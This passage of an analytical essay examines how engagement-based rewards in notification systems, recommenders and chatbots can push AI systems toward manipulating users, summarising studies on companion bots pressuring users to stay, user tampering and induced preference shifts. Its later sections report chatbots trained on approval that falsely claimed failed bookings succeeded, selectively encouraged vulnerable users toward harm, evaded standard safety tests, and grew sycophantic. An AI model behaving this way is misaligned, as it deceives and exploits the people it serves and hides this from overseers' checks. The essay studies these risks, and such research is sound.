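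De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by recruiting 1,161 adults to chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot answered with one of six fixed replies, and participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

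| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the bot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Protest at not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the bot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

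Every kind of pressure kept people chatting longer. Their answers to a questionnaire linked the effect of the hint to curiosity, and linked many of the extra messages after the other replies to anger. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect, even when the bot pleaded. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had gone on writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment.

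The hint kept people longest. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them significantly more inclined to quit. On these figures, a system rewarded for time spent would favour the hint, even with a penalty for opt-outs. This assumes that people would act as they said they would, which the experiment could not test because participants had no app to quit.

De Freitas and colleagues did not establish whether such replies come from training for engagement, instructions from the developers or an unplanned side effect of adjusting the models, perhaps by training them on users' approval. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a clinging reply there may come from a personality that another user wrote. The contrast with Flourish is consistent with a commercial motive, since Flourish was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, but it also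 differs from the others in purpose and design.

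## What an engagement reward measures and what it misses

A reward based on time spent does not measure whether people are glad they stayed, and the rewards used for notifications and discounts mostly do not either.

| System | What earns reward | What reduces it | Term for the user's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter notifications | Opens, with later ones discounted | Nothing directly, though ignored messages lower the expected number of later opens | None |
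| LinkedIn notifications | Visits and predicted clicks | Each message sent | None |
| Douyin notifications | Becoming active that day | Switching notifications off | Only the switch-off |
| Duolingo reminders | A lesson soon after the reminder | Nothing | None |
| Taobao Live coupons | Revenue after the discount | The discount itself | None |
| Taobao Special Offer Edition bonuses | A login the next day | Nothing, though a separate step subtracts the cost of the bonus | None |
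| Aampe's messages for a delivery app | Visits, signs of interest and purchases | No penalty reported | None |

Switching notifications off is a crude way for users to judge them. Someone who finds half her notifications useless may keep them on for the sake of the other half, and the reward then does not reflect her dissatisfaction. Prabhakar and colleagues list switching notifications off among the ways LinkedIn's users can respond, but their reward penalises only the number of messages.

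Small differences in what a reward counts can change how a system treats people. The system that Zhang and colleagues built for Douyin earns a reward of 1 when a user becomes active and nothing more for the rest of the day. It gains nothing by notifying someone who has already opened the app that day, whereas a system rewarded for minutes of use would. But it still gains from each extra day of use, so it earns five fewer rewards a week from someone who prefers to use Douyin only on weekends than from someone who uses it every day.

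A policy's behavior also depends on the weight given to each measure in the reward. Prabhakar and colleagues trained ten policies with each of four weights for visits, using the same algorithm and data. The policies with a higher weight sent more notifications. LinkedIn sets such weights from earlier experiments and from statistical links between each measure and the company's long-term goals.

Companies often treat behaviour as evidence of what people want, an assumption economists call *revealed preference*. Meta's explanatory page for users, *Facebook Notifications AI system*, lists a prediction of how likely "you want to receive this notification". One input to that prediction is how many notifications of the same type the person has clicked. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious about Twitter's reward, discounted opens, which they call "still not the true objective".

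### How far a long horizon protects users

The usual defence of these rewards is that a company planning ahead has to keep its users happy, because unhappy users leave. Several long tests support this. In the Facebook test that Sigerson and colleagues describe, for example, filtering notifications eventually raised use.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for posts and videos, based on public evidence and a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group of users, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube gave lower rankings to videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was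 down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a holdout group.

A myopic policy would have got all of these decisions wrong. But the tests measured success by use, so they don't show that people wanted to spend the extra time. They show that poor notifications and poor videos can eventually make people visit less often, but other harms may not have that effect.

The send decision from earlier shows why, with p as the chance of an open, q as the chance of an opt-out and 20 future opens as the value of a user the app can reach. Now suppose that a message also has a probability g of strengthening the user's habit of checking the app, which raises her value to 30. The two choices become:

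Send: p + γ[(1 − q − g) × 20 + g × 30]

Wait: γ × 20

Sending is worthwhile when p is greater than γ(20q − 10g). With γ at 0.99 and q at 0.5%, as before, a g of 0.5% lowers the threshold from about 10% to about 5%. If g is 1%, the threshold is 0 and the system always sends.

A long-run policy can even send more messages than a myopic one. If the reward subtracts 0.05 opens for each message, similar to the per-message penalty in LinkedIn's reward, a myopic policy holds back any message with less than a 5% chance of being opened. With g at 1.5%, the long-run threshold is 0.05 + 0.99 × (0.10 − 0.15), or about 0.05%, so the long-run policy sends almost everything.

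The ten extra opens might come from a woman who is pleased to have taken up Spanish again, or from one who now checks her phone at dinner and wishes she didn't. Both count the same toward the reward. Because the reward depends on people's value to the company, it discourages harm that makes them leave but encourages harm that makes them stay.

In practice, systems also optimise over shorter horizons than the defence requires. O'Brien and colleagues think the right discount factor for Twitter may be very close to 1, because it matters whether someone still uses the platform a year later. But such a high factor is hard to measure and optimise. A system that adds up rewards over a day or a month gives little weight to the eventual departure of someone who is slowly losing patience and will leave next year.

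### Impulses and considered wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show when a company can conclude that people who keep coming back are getting something out of it. Its analogy is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

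The model divides a user into an impulsive side and a considered side. She looks through a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each one, her considered side wants another with probability a, so she wants 1/(1 − a) items on average. Each is worth v to her, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. Once she has had enough, each item still has a probability m of triggering an impulse to see the next, and she can't leave until an item fails to do so. Kleinberg and colleagues call m *moreishness*. The averages for a visit are:

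Items viewed = 1/(1 − a) + m/(1 − m)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − a) − Wm/(1 − m)

Her considered side decides whether to visit, and she stays away if the expected benefit is negative. If v is 3, W is 1 and a is 0.8, she wants five items.

| Moreishness (m) | Items viewed | Unwanted items | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 9 | 1 |
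| 92% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the content gets more moreish, the company sees her visits get longer, but she benefits less from them. At 92%, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so she quits. One of the most engaged users has suddenly left, which looks baffling from the outside.

Suppose the company instead improves its content, so that she wants nine items rather than five, and m stays at 0. She again views nine items, but her benefit is 18, compared with 6 when m is 80%. Her visit is the same length in both cases, so the company can't tell from visit length which change it made, however much data it collects.

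Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can adjust only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. In the example, that setting is about 91%, where the user views 15 items and would have been just as well off elsewhere. A company that plans over a long horizon therefore has a strong reason not to go past that point, because she would leave, but no reason to stop well short of it.

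In the model, some appeal to impulse can benefit users, because moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If the value of each item in the example rose from 3 to 3 + m, she would be best off with moreishness at about 55%, where her benefit would be 11.5. Engagement would still be highest at about 94%, where her benefit would again be zero. Content can also hold people longer without any appeal to impulse, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. If little of the content is moreish and the items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' benefit.

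In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even a company that wants its users to be happy goes wrong, because it treats behaviour as a measure of happiness. One weakness of their argument is that they don't estimate how moreish any real app is. Another is that they assume a user can predict what a visit will be worth to her on average. They also count only her considered wishes as her real ones, but some people are too strict with themselves when they reflect and are glad afterwards that they gave in.

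Kleinberg and colleagues' model covers only feeds, and notifications may make the problem worse. The researchers suggest that a company look at how many people choose to visit as well as how long they stay, because in the model a person's considered side decides whether to visit. But someone who taps a suspenseful notification may not have considered the visit at all. The number of visits would then be a poorer guide to what people want, and the risk of users quitting would restrain the company less.

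### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's feed selected with what people said they wanted. At the time, the feed ranked tweets by predicted replies, retweets and other kinds of engagement. It targeted the same kind of measure as the rewards above, though it was not a reinforcement learning system and the experiment did not cover notifications.

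The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, saying how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The figures below show how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the newest tweets varied.

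| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also favoured tweets that expressed hostility towards a political group, by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading, people thought less of their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better of their own side.

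Engagement was a weak guide to what Twitter users wanted, and for political tweets it was misleading. There the algorithm moved away from what people said they wanted, even though Twitter's own tests had found that it got them to spend more time on the site. For tweets in general, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier.

Each participant saw both sets of tweets, so differences between people can't explain the results. But the participants were younger than Twitter's users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and people don't normally read a feed by rating 20 tweets in a row. The effects also may not last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps over up to three months.

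### Early signs that someone will return

If immediate engagement is a poor guide, a company can look for behaviour that predicts whether people will still be using its product later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest did this. Pinterest users browse images called pins and save the ones they like.

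The researchers looked at Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became much more active, using Pinterest on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers used a statistical model to predict who would do so based on a single day's behaviour. Given one person who became active and one who did not, the model correctly identified which was which about 65 to 70% of the time.

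People who clicked on more pins and glanced at more subjects were more likely to return, but people who see more pins also click on more of them. When the researchers divided each person's actions by the number of pins she saw and compared the result with her own recent average, clicking and glancing predicted a lower chance of return, while saving pins and exploring a subject in depth still predicted a higher one.

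Pinterest then added predictions of such behaviour to its ranking models. One reward is a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation. Another counts people taking up a new kind of interest. A penalty applies to pins that people open and leave almost at once. The discounted sum comes from reinforcement learning, but the models are ordinary prediction models that learn from observed behaviour. When Pinterest added the reward for deeper sessions to its notifications, weekly active users rose by about 0.11%, and visits that included an action such as a save or a search rose by 0.14%.

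Pinterest at first applied the penalty to any pin that a user closed within a second. The overall figures for the main feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were using Pinterest less and were less likely to return. Pinterest then shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and the trend turned positive for both groups. People also hid and reported fewer pins. Hiding or reporting a pin is closer to a judgement of it than most of the other measures are.

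Rewarding saves is probably better than rewarding clicks, because saving a recipe takes more thought than tapping on it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants also thought that deliberate acts, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, did more for long-term use than passive ones. But Pinterest chose its signals by whether they predict that a user will return. It also found that people who stay more than 20 minutes come back sooner than those who stay less, by a median of about 2.7 hours. Both welcome and unwanted habits would produce that pattern.

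### Asking people

Surveys measure users' wishes more directly than engagement does. Milli and colleagues simulated a survey-based feed by taking the 20 or so tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's own and made people happier. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

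What people say they want can therefore also be bad for others. Ranking the less hostile tweet higher when two had the same rating greatly reduced the problem. The simulation was also limited because Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets. With more to choose from, people might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

Most platforms in the workshop already used surveys about particular posts or videos. The main obstacle is that they get too few answers. A company records every click, but it can ask about only a small fraction of what people see, so it trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a model that accurate would pick the better of two posts about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The predictions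 also rest partly on engagement, so they keep some of the flaws of an engagement reward.

Asking users questions also interrupts them. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) examines this problem in simulations based on 42 participants in HeartSteps, a health app that encourages people to walk. The reward was each person's commitment to being active, and the program decided each day whether to measure it. Measuring every day worked best when measuring did no harm, but never measuring worked best when it had even a minimal negative effect. In that second case, a program that learned when to measure started slowly, but its reward later grew faster than that of the program that never measured.

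Kleinberg and colleagues propose a use for surveys that needs fewer responses than making satisfaction the reward. A company could check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, and rely less on engagement if they don't. It could also compare satisfaction after short and long visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming.

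Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom move overall satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. A company that finds no change in satisfaction may have done no harm, or it may have surveyed too few people for too short a time to detect it.

Even rough answers could change the send decision. In the habit example with g at 1%, suppose half the people who form a habit are glad of it and half are not. If the company counts a welcome habit as 10 opens gained and an unwanted one as 10 lost, the gains and losses cancel out and the threshold returns to about 10%. The company would have to ask people some weeks later, once the habit had formed, and accept fewer visits.

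### Goals that users set

Users could also say in advance what they want from an app. Someone learning Spanish might choose three lessons a week, and the system would earn a reward for each of the first three and nothing for a fourth. This removes the incentive to push for more lessons than the learner chose. It doesn't prevent nagging, because a message that pressures the learner into the third lesson still earns the full reward, so the system would also need a limit on messages.

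Giving no credit for use beyond the user's goal is a real sacrifice for a company that earns money from adverts. Many people would also never set a goal. Cunningham and colleagues found that people often make little use of the controls platforms already offer, such as a button to see less of something, although the choices they do make agree well with surveys and measures of quality. The company's default goal would therefore apply to most users.

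A company could instead ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with how much they do spend. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of moreishness but warn against simply minimising it, because a person who never opens the app has no gap. A milder option is to let people add break reminders to their feeds. In the model, the reminders shorten visits and can leave people better off if the content is very moreish, but make little difference otherwise.

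### What HeartSteps does about burden

HeartSteps comes closer to its users' own aims, since people join its trials to become more active. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the reinforcement learning algorithm designed for a 90-day trial with people who had stage 1 high blood pressure. Five times a day, at times each participant had chosen, the algorithm decided whether to send a suggestion to be active. It sent nothing if sensors indicated that the person might be driving.

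The immediate reward is based on the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Liao and colleagues point out that most earlier health apps of this kind optimised only the immediate response, which can lead an app to send too many prompts. They had evidence of the problem from a first trial, in which 37 inactive adults got suggestions at random for 42 days. The suggestions became less effective as the trial went on. When people had recently received many prompts, the suggestions also seemed to work less well and to be followed by less walking later.

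The new algorithm keeps a running measure of recent prompts, called the *dosage*:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + (1 if the app has sent any prompt since the last decision, 0 if not)

The dosage falls by about 23% over a day without prompts and by half in just under three days. It approaches 20 after a long run of prompts at every opportunity. The algorithm sends a suggestion only if the expected gain in steps exceeds the estimated later loss at the current dosage. This threshold is like the one in the notification example, but it rises after many prompts and falls again after a rest. Twitter's streak model makes no such adjustment for a rest.

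Planning this way has drawbacks. Step counts are noisy, partly because a wristband can mistake hand movements for steps, and people may lose interest before an algorithm has learned much about them. Liao and colleagues therefore used a very simple model of later effects and gave the algorithm a head start with data from the first trial. They also made it choose partly at random so that researchers could analyse the results afterwards, which means participants will sometimes get a prompt that the algorithm rates as probably not worthwhile.

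The algorithm also estimates burden only from behaviour, as a later loss of steps. Nobody asks participants how they feel about the prompts, so if someone finds them tiresome but walks anyway, the estimate doesn't include their irritation.

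## How a policy can learn to change its users

HeartSteps accounts for the fatigue its prompts cause. A system that plans ahead can also choose messages because they will make people easier to engage later.

Suppose a shopping app sends a woman one message a day for 30 days. She opens 20% of messages about gardening, her hobby, and 10% of flash-sale alerts. But each alert makes her a little keener on sales and raises the chance that she opens the next one by 3 percentage points, up to 40%. Gardening messages would bring 6 opens over the month. Alerts would bring about 2.4 in the first ten days and 8 in the next twenty, so a policy that maximises total opens sends alerts.

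The change in what she wants is a *preference shift*, a change that the system's own actions caused. It can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The reward counts opens, so a policy that turns her into a bargain hunter scores higher than one that serves the interest she already had, whether or not she regrets what she buys.

With the discount factor at 0, the system compares 20% with 10% and sends gardening messages every day. A myopic policy can still change people by accident if the message with the best immediate response is also habit-forming, but its training doesn't reward the change. Keeping every system myopic therefore looks like a simple safeguard.

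### How retraining brings the incentive back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this safeguard can fail. In one test, a program chooses at each step between a selfish and a generous action. The selfish action earns half a point more immediately, but the generous one adds a full point to the next step's reward. A myopic learner should always choose the selfish action, and with ordinary training the program did.

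The researchers then trained many such programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Programs that happened to be generous were collecting the delayed points, so they scored higher and were copied more often. Although each program still learned only from its immediate reward, the population often ended up mostly generous, as if the programs had planned ahead. This happened more with larger populations and more frequent copying.

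One myopic method, Q-learning, failed without any copying. In three of five runs, the program kept choosing the generous action 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so a generous step tended to coincide with the bonus from the previous generous step, and Q-learning credited that bonus to the current action.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article use the service less. Copying the best learners made predictions of clicks more accurate, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster and further, until one type of reader usually dominated. A system can improve its average both by changing the readers who stay and by driving away those it finds hard to engage. The researchers built both effects into the simulation, so it shows only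 that selection can amplify them.

A marketing team can create the same kind of selection by running several myopic policies for a month and keeping the one with the most visits. If one of them happens to get users into the habit of checking the app, it will tend to win, and the team will start the next round from it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta develops chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in a loop of this kind. Training improves one reply at a time, mainly using the judgements of paid annotators. But Meta also tests new versions on users for seven days, measuring how regularly and how much they engage, and trains the next version on recent conversations. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second. A version could do well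 in such a test by giving better replies or by making people want more chat by the end of the week, and the results can't show which happened.

Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the learners among different sets of users, so that no learner benefits from changes it has made. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. It would also have a drawback in marketing, because if users moved to a different policy every day, a policy that wore them out would not be penalized for it.

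### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines systems that do plan ahead. It begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Any accurate account of what happens next must therefore include the user's actual opinions and interests, which the system can't observe.

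The researchers drew this as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through the things they affect, to the reward. Two of the routes are:

recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → reward

A recommender system can earn reward by finding articles the user likes, as intended, or by changing what she likes. User tampering is *learnable* if the system can influence opinions and doing so would raise its expected reward. The system *exploits* it if, in at least one state, its policy recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

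Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would exploit its ability to change users by simulating readers who each receive 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each right-wing article she receives makes her more partisan, which multiplies her chance of clicking on later left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing readers react to left-wing articles in the same way. The researchers based this reaction on a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

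This reader would click on about 12 of the 30 articles if they were all left-wing. Suppose that each right-wing article raises her chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 8% of its current level. Antagonising her first with eight right-wing articles would bring in only 0.8 clicks but raise that chance to 74%, and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would then bring in about 16 more. The total would be about 17 clicks, five more than from left-wing articles alone.

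The researchers trained a Q-learning system on five kinds of reader, with a reward of 1 per click and a discount factor of 0.999. It learned to do much the same thing. With left-wing readers, it used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify their leanings, sent mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then sent mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It sent mostly centrist articles to centrists, whose opinions could not change in the simulation. It went through the same three phases with partisan readers whose profiles were not in the training data.

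Similar rewards went to a much simpler policy that recommended at random for the first third and then used only the source that had done best. So tampering was barely necessary for a good score, but repeated training kept producing it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies proposed for a related problem, in which a system interferes with the rule that calculates its reward, don't apply here. In their simulation, the rule stays fixed, with every click worth 1, but the user changes. Several of the remedies also require that the system's observations reveal nothing about the hidden quantity it might tamper with. A recommender can't meet that condition because it has to learn from clicks, which depend on users' opinions.

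In principle, a company could remove the system's incentive to change users by modeling each user's preferences at the start and rewarding the system for the engagement this model predicts, regardless of what the user actually does. But if a user became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep treating her as uninterested. To update the model fairly, the company would have to separate changes she made herself from changes the system caused.

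The authors acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform and shows only that tampering can be learned. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, rewarded simulated recommenders specifically for shifting political beliefs, to illustrate the danger that an operator might one day do this on purpose. Sparr did not argue that anyone was doing it or yet could.

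### Putting a price on the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate the two kinds of change. Their method first trains a model on records of what people saw and what they chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences, then predicts her next choice using an assumed rule that links preferences to choices. To evaluate a new policy before launch, the company tests it on simulated users. The policy makes recommendations, the model predicts the user's choice, and the company adds that choice to the user's history and repeats the process. This forecasts how preferences would drift under the policy.

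The next step is to decide which drifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They pick reference points they consider fairly safe and treat distance from them as a warning. One is the preferences the user started with. The other is the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which they call natural shifts. Training then maximises

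E(now) + ν₁E(start) + ν₂E(natural)

Each E measures how engaging the chosen items are, judged by the user's current preferences, initial preferences, or preferences after natural shifts. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two measures count. If a policy turns a keen hiker into a follower of celebrity gossip, the gossip scores well by her current preferences and badly by the other two.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, giving all three terms equal weight.

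| Policy | Engagement by present preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run policy got the most engagement by driving nearly everyone's preferences to one spot, where choices were easy to predict. The myopic policy pushed people the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-run policy left people much closer to both reference points. The penalty also cut its engagement by about 30%, to below that of the unpenalised myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

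These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. When the researchers instead trained and evaluated policies with the learned model, as a company would have to, the penalised policy still scored higher. But the model estimated the unpenalised policy's total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, so a company relying on that estimate would have underestimated the damage.

The researchers also designed the simulation so that shifting people's preferences would increase the policy's reward, which they note is not true of every real setting. Their reference points, random recommendations and people's starting preferences, are also debatable. Random recommendations influence people too, and a penalty for moving people away from their starting preferences would discourage a language app from helping someone discover that she enjoys Spanish. For notifications, a holdout group that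 receives none is a more natural comparison.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Recommenders choose among existing items, whereas a language model can compose whatever wording earns reward from a particular person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users, played by other language models. After each round, they used the highest-rated conversations as good examples for training and the lowest-rated as bad ones.

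The chatbots began with safety training and mostly behaved well, but within a few rounds they learned to exploit what the ratings missed. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbots said the booking had gone through. They encouraged users who wanted support for drinking or gambling, and left out the drawbacks when users were unsure about doing something harmful.

The researchers then made only some users in the therapy conversations manipulable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when 2% of users were manipulable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It identified the manipulable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist. In another experiment, where half the users were manipulable, the only clue was a preference for red over blue, and the chatbot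 learned to use that too. When there was no clue at the start, it probed users during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully with 75% of manipulable users and 20% of the others.

A marketing system often has far more information than this about each customer, as Liu's coupon system did. If a policy treated 2% of customers badly and the rest well, average satisfaction would hardly change.

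Standard tests of flattery and toxicity mostly failed to reveal the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on those tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

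Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots on simulated users, and some of their set-ups were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. They distinguish their findings from user tampering because the chatbots exploited weaknesses that the users already had and did not lastingly change what those users wanted. Training the chatbots to plan as many as ten steps ahead was unstable and produced no more harm than training them to plan one or two steps ahead.

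Later work has involved real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI assistant partly on the heart reactions people leave on its replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. In a live test, a version that gave hearts a small weight raised the rate by 9.7%, and one with three times the weight raised it by 28%. The replies became more cheerful, but helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

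People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the more heavily trained version, which sometimes said it turn after turn. Training on hearts can therefore shorten conversations, whereas some companion apps use farewells to keep people talking. Whether training pushes toward longer or shorter conversations depends on what the company measures. Han and colleagues add that slow signals, such as whether a user returns, can be much harder to model.

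More worryingly, training a model on people's approval can make it more flattering, because people like flattering replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when the user mentioned deceiving someone. Flattering replies also increased people's trust in the model. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn overly flattering updates from its live product. Misleading text can also win over an audience. When El and Zou trained models to write social media posts for a simulated audience, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

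### Are real preferences movable enough?

The argument holds only if messages change people enough to affect later reward. In some ways they clearly do. Coupons can, within days, change what shoppers see as a good price, and poor adverts can make people less inclined to click on other adverts.

Evidence for deeper change is weaker. The Facebook and Instagram experiment that Milli and colleagues cite, for instance, found no significant effect on political hostility. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

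Changes in users' tastes are hard to measure because better targeting has much the same effect on engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a system that rarely shows someone a kind of content gets little evidence of whether she likes it. A campaign that shows her more of it can reveal a taste she already had, and her engagement may stay higher afterwards because the system now serves her better. In the shopping example, the woman may always have liked sales.

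A company could test whether a policy changes its users or only learns more about them. It would randomly assign users to either a long-run policy or a myopic one, which considers only immediate responses, for several months, then send both groups the same randomly chosen messages. The system couldn't use its knowledge of users to choose those final messages, so if the groups still responded differently, the policies had probably changed them.

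### Can an algorithm pick up so slow an effect?

The simulations made it easy for a policy to learn to change its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated readers changed within 30 recommendations, and the algorithm could train on as many of them as necessary.

Suppose a type of message raises the average number of times people open an app over the next three months from 20 to 20.2, and the number varies between people with a standard deviation of 20. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large platform has that many users, but a learning system would have to find the effect separately for different kinds of people, among thousands of other messages. Short planning horizons, like those at Douyin and Facebook, make the effect even harder to find.

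On present evidence, a notification system is more likely to learn fast effects, such as fatigue and price expectations, than to learn to cultivate a new taste over a year. But Williams and colleagues' chatbots did harm without any long-range planning, because a user's weakness and the reward for exploiting it were in the same conversation. And in Krueger and colleagues' tests, selection among finished policies favoured delayed effects that no single learner was trying to produce. A company that compares policies over months could similarly select for slow changes in its users without any algorithm detecting them.

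### What deployed systems have been shown to do

No published experiment appears to show a deployed marketing system learning to make people easier to engage by changing what they want. The direct demonstrations by Krueger, Kasirzadeh, Carroll, Williams and their colleagues all come from simulations. Meta's chatbot studies involved training on real users' responses, but they measured reactions and engagement, not preferences.

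Liu's coupon policy is the closest example. It learned from real customers, and it gave new ones smaller discounts than a policy that ignored later effects did. It therefore chose differently because its actions change how people respond. That would meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploiting tampering if a customer's sense of the normal price counts as a preference, but Liu did not measure whether the policy changed what customers expected to pay. The test is also so broad that a system that sends fewer messages to avoid boring people would meet it, since that system also acts on its influence over them.

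### Which influence is legitimate?

Teachers, friends and advertisers all change what people want, so changing what people want is not objectionable in itself. Krueger and colleagues say they would not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, so they would rather remove a system's incentive to change people than reward it for keeping them the same.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses two grounds for objecting. The first is manipulation, which some philosophers define as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities to steer her towards someone else's ends. An advert can be manipulative in this sense, but people can usually see that it is an advert. A customer who gets small coupons at first and larger ones later can't see that the coupons form a sequence, or that other people get a different one. The second ground is that behaviour can conflict with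 people's considered wishes, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. *Recommended Selves* draws on the economist Amartya Sen to argue that discovering those wishes takes introspection and discussion.

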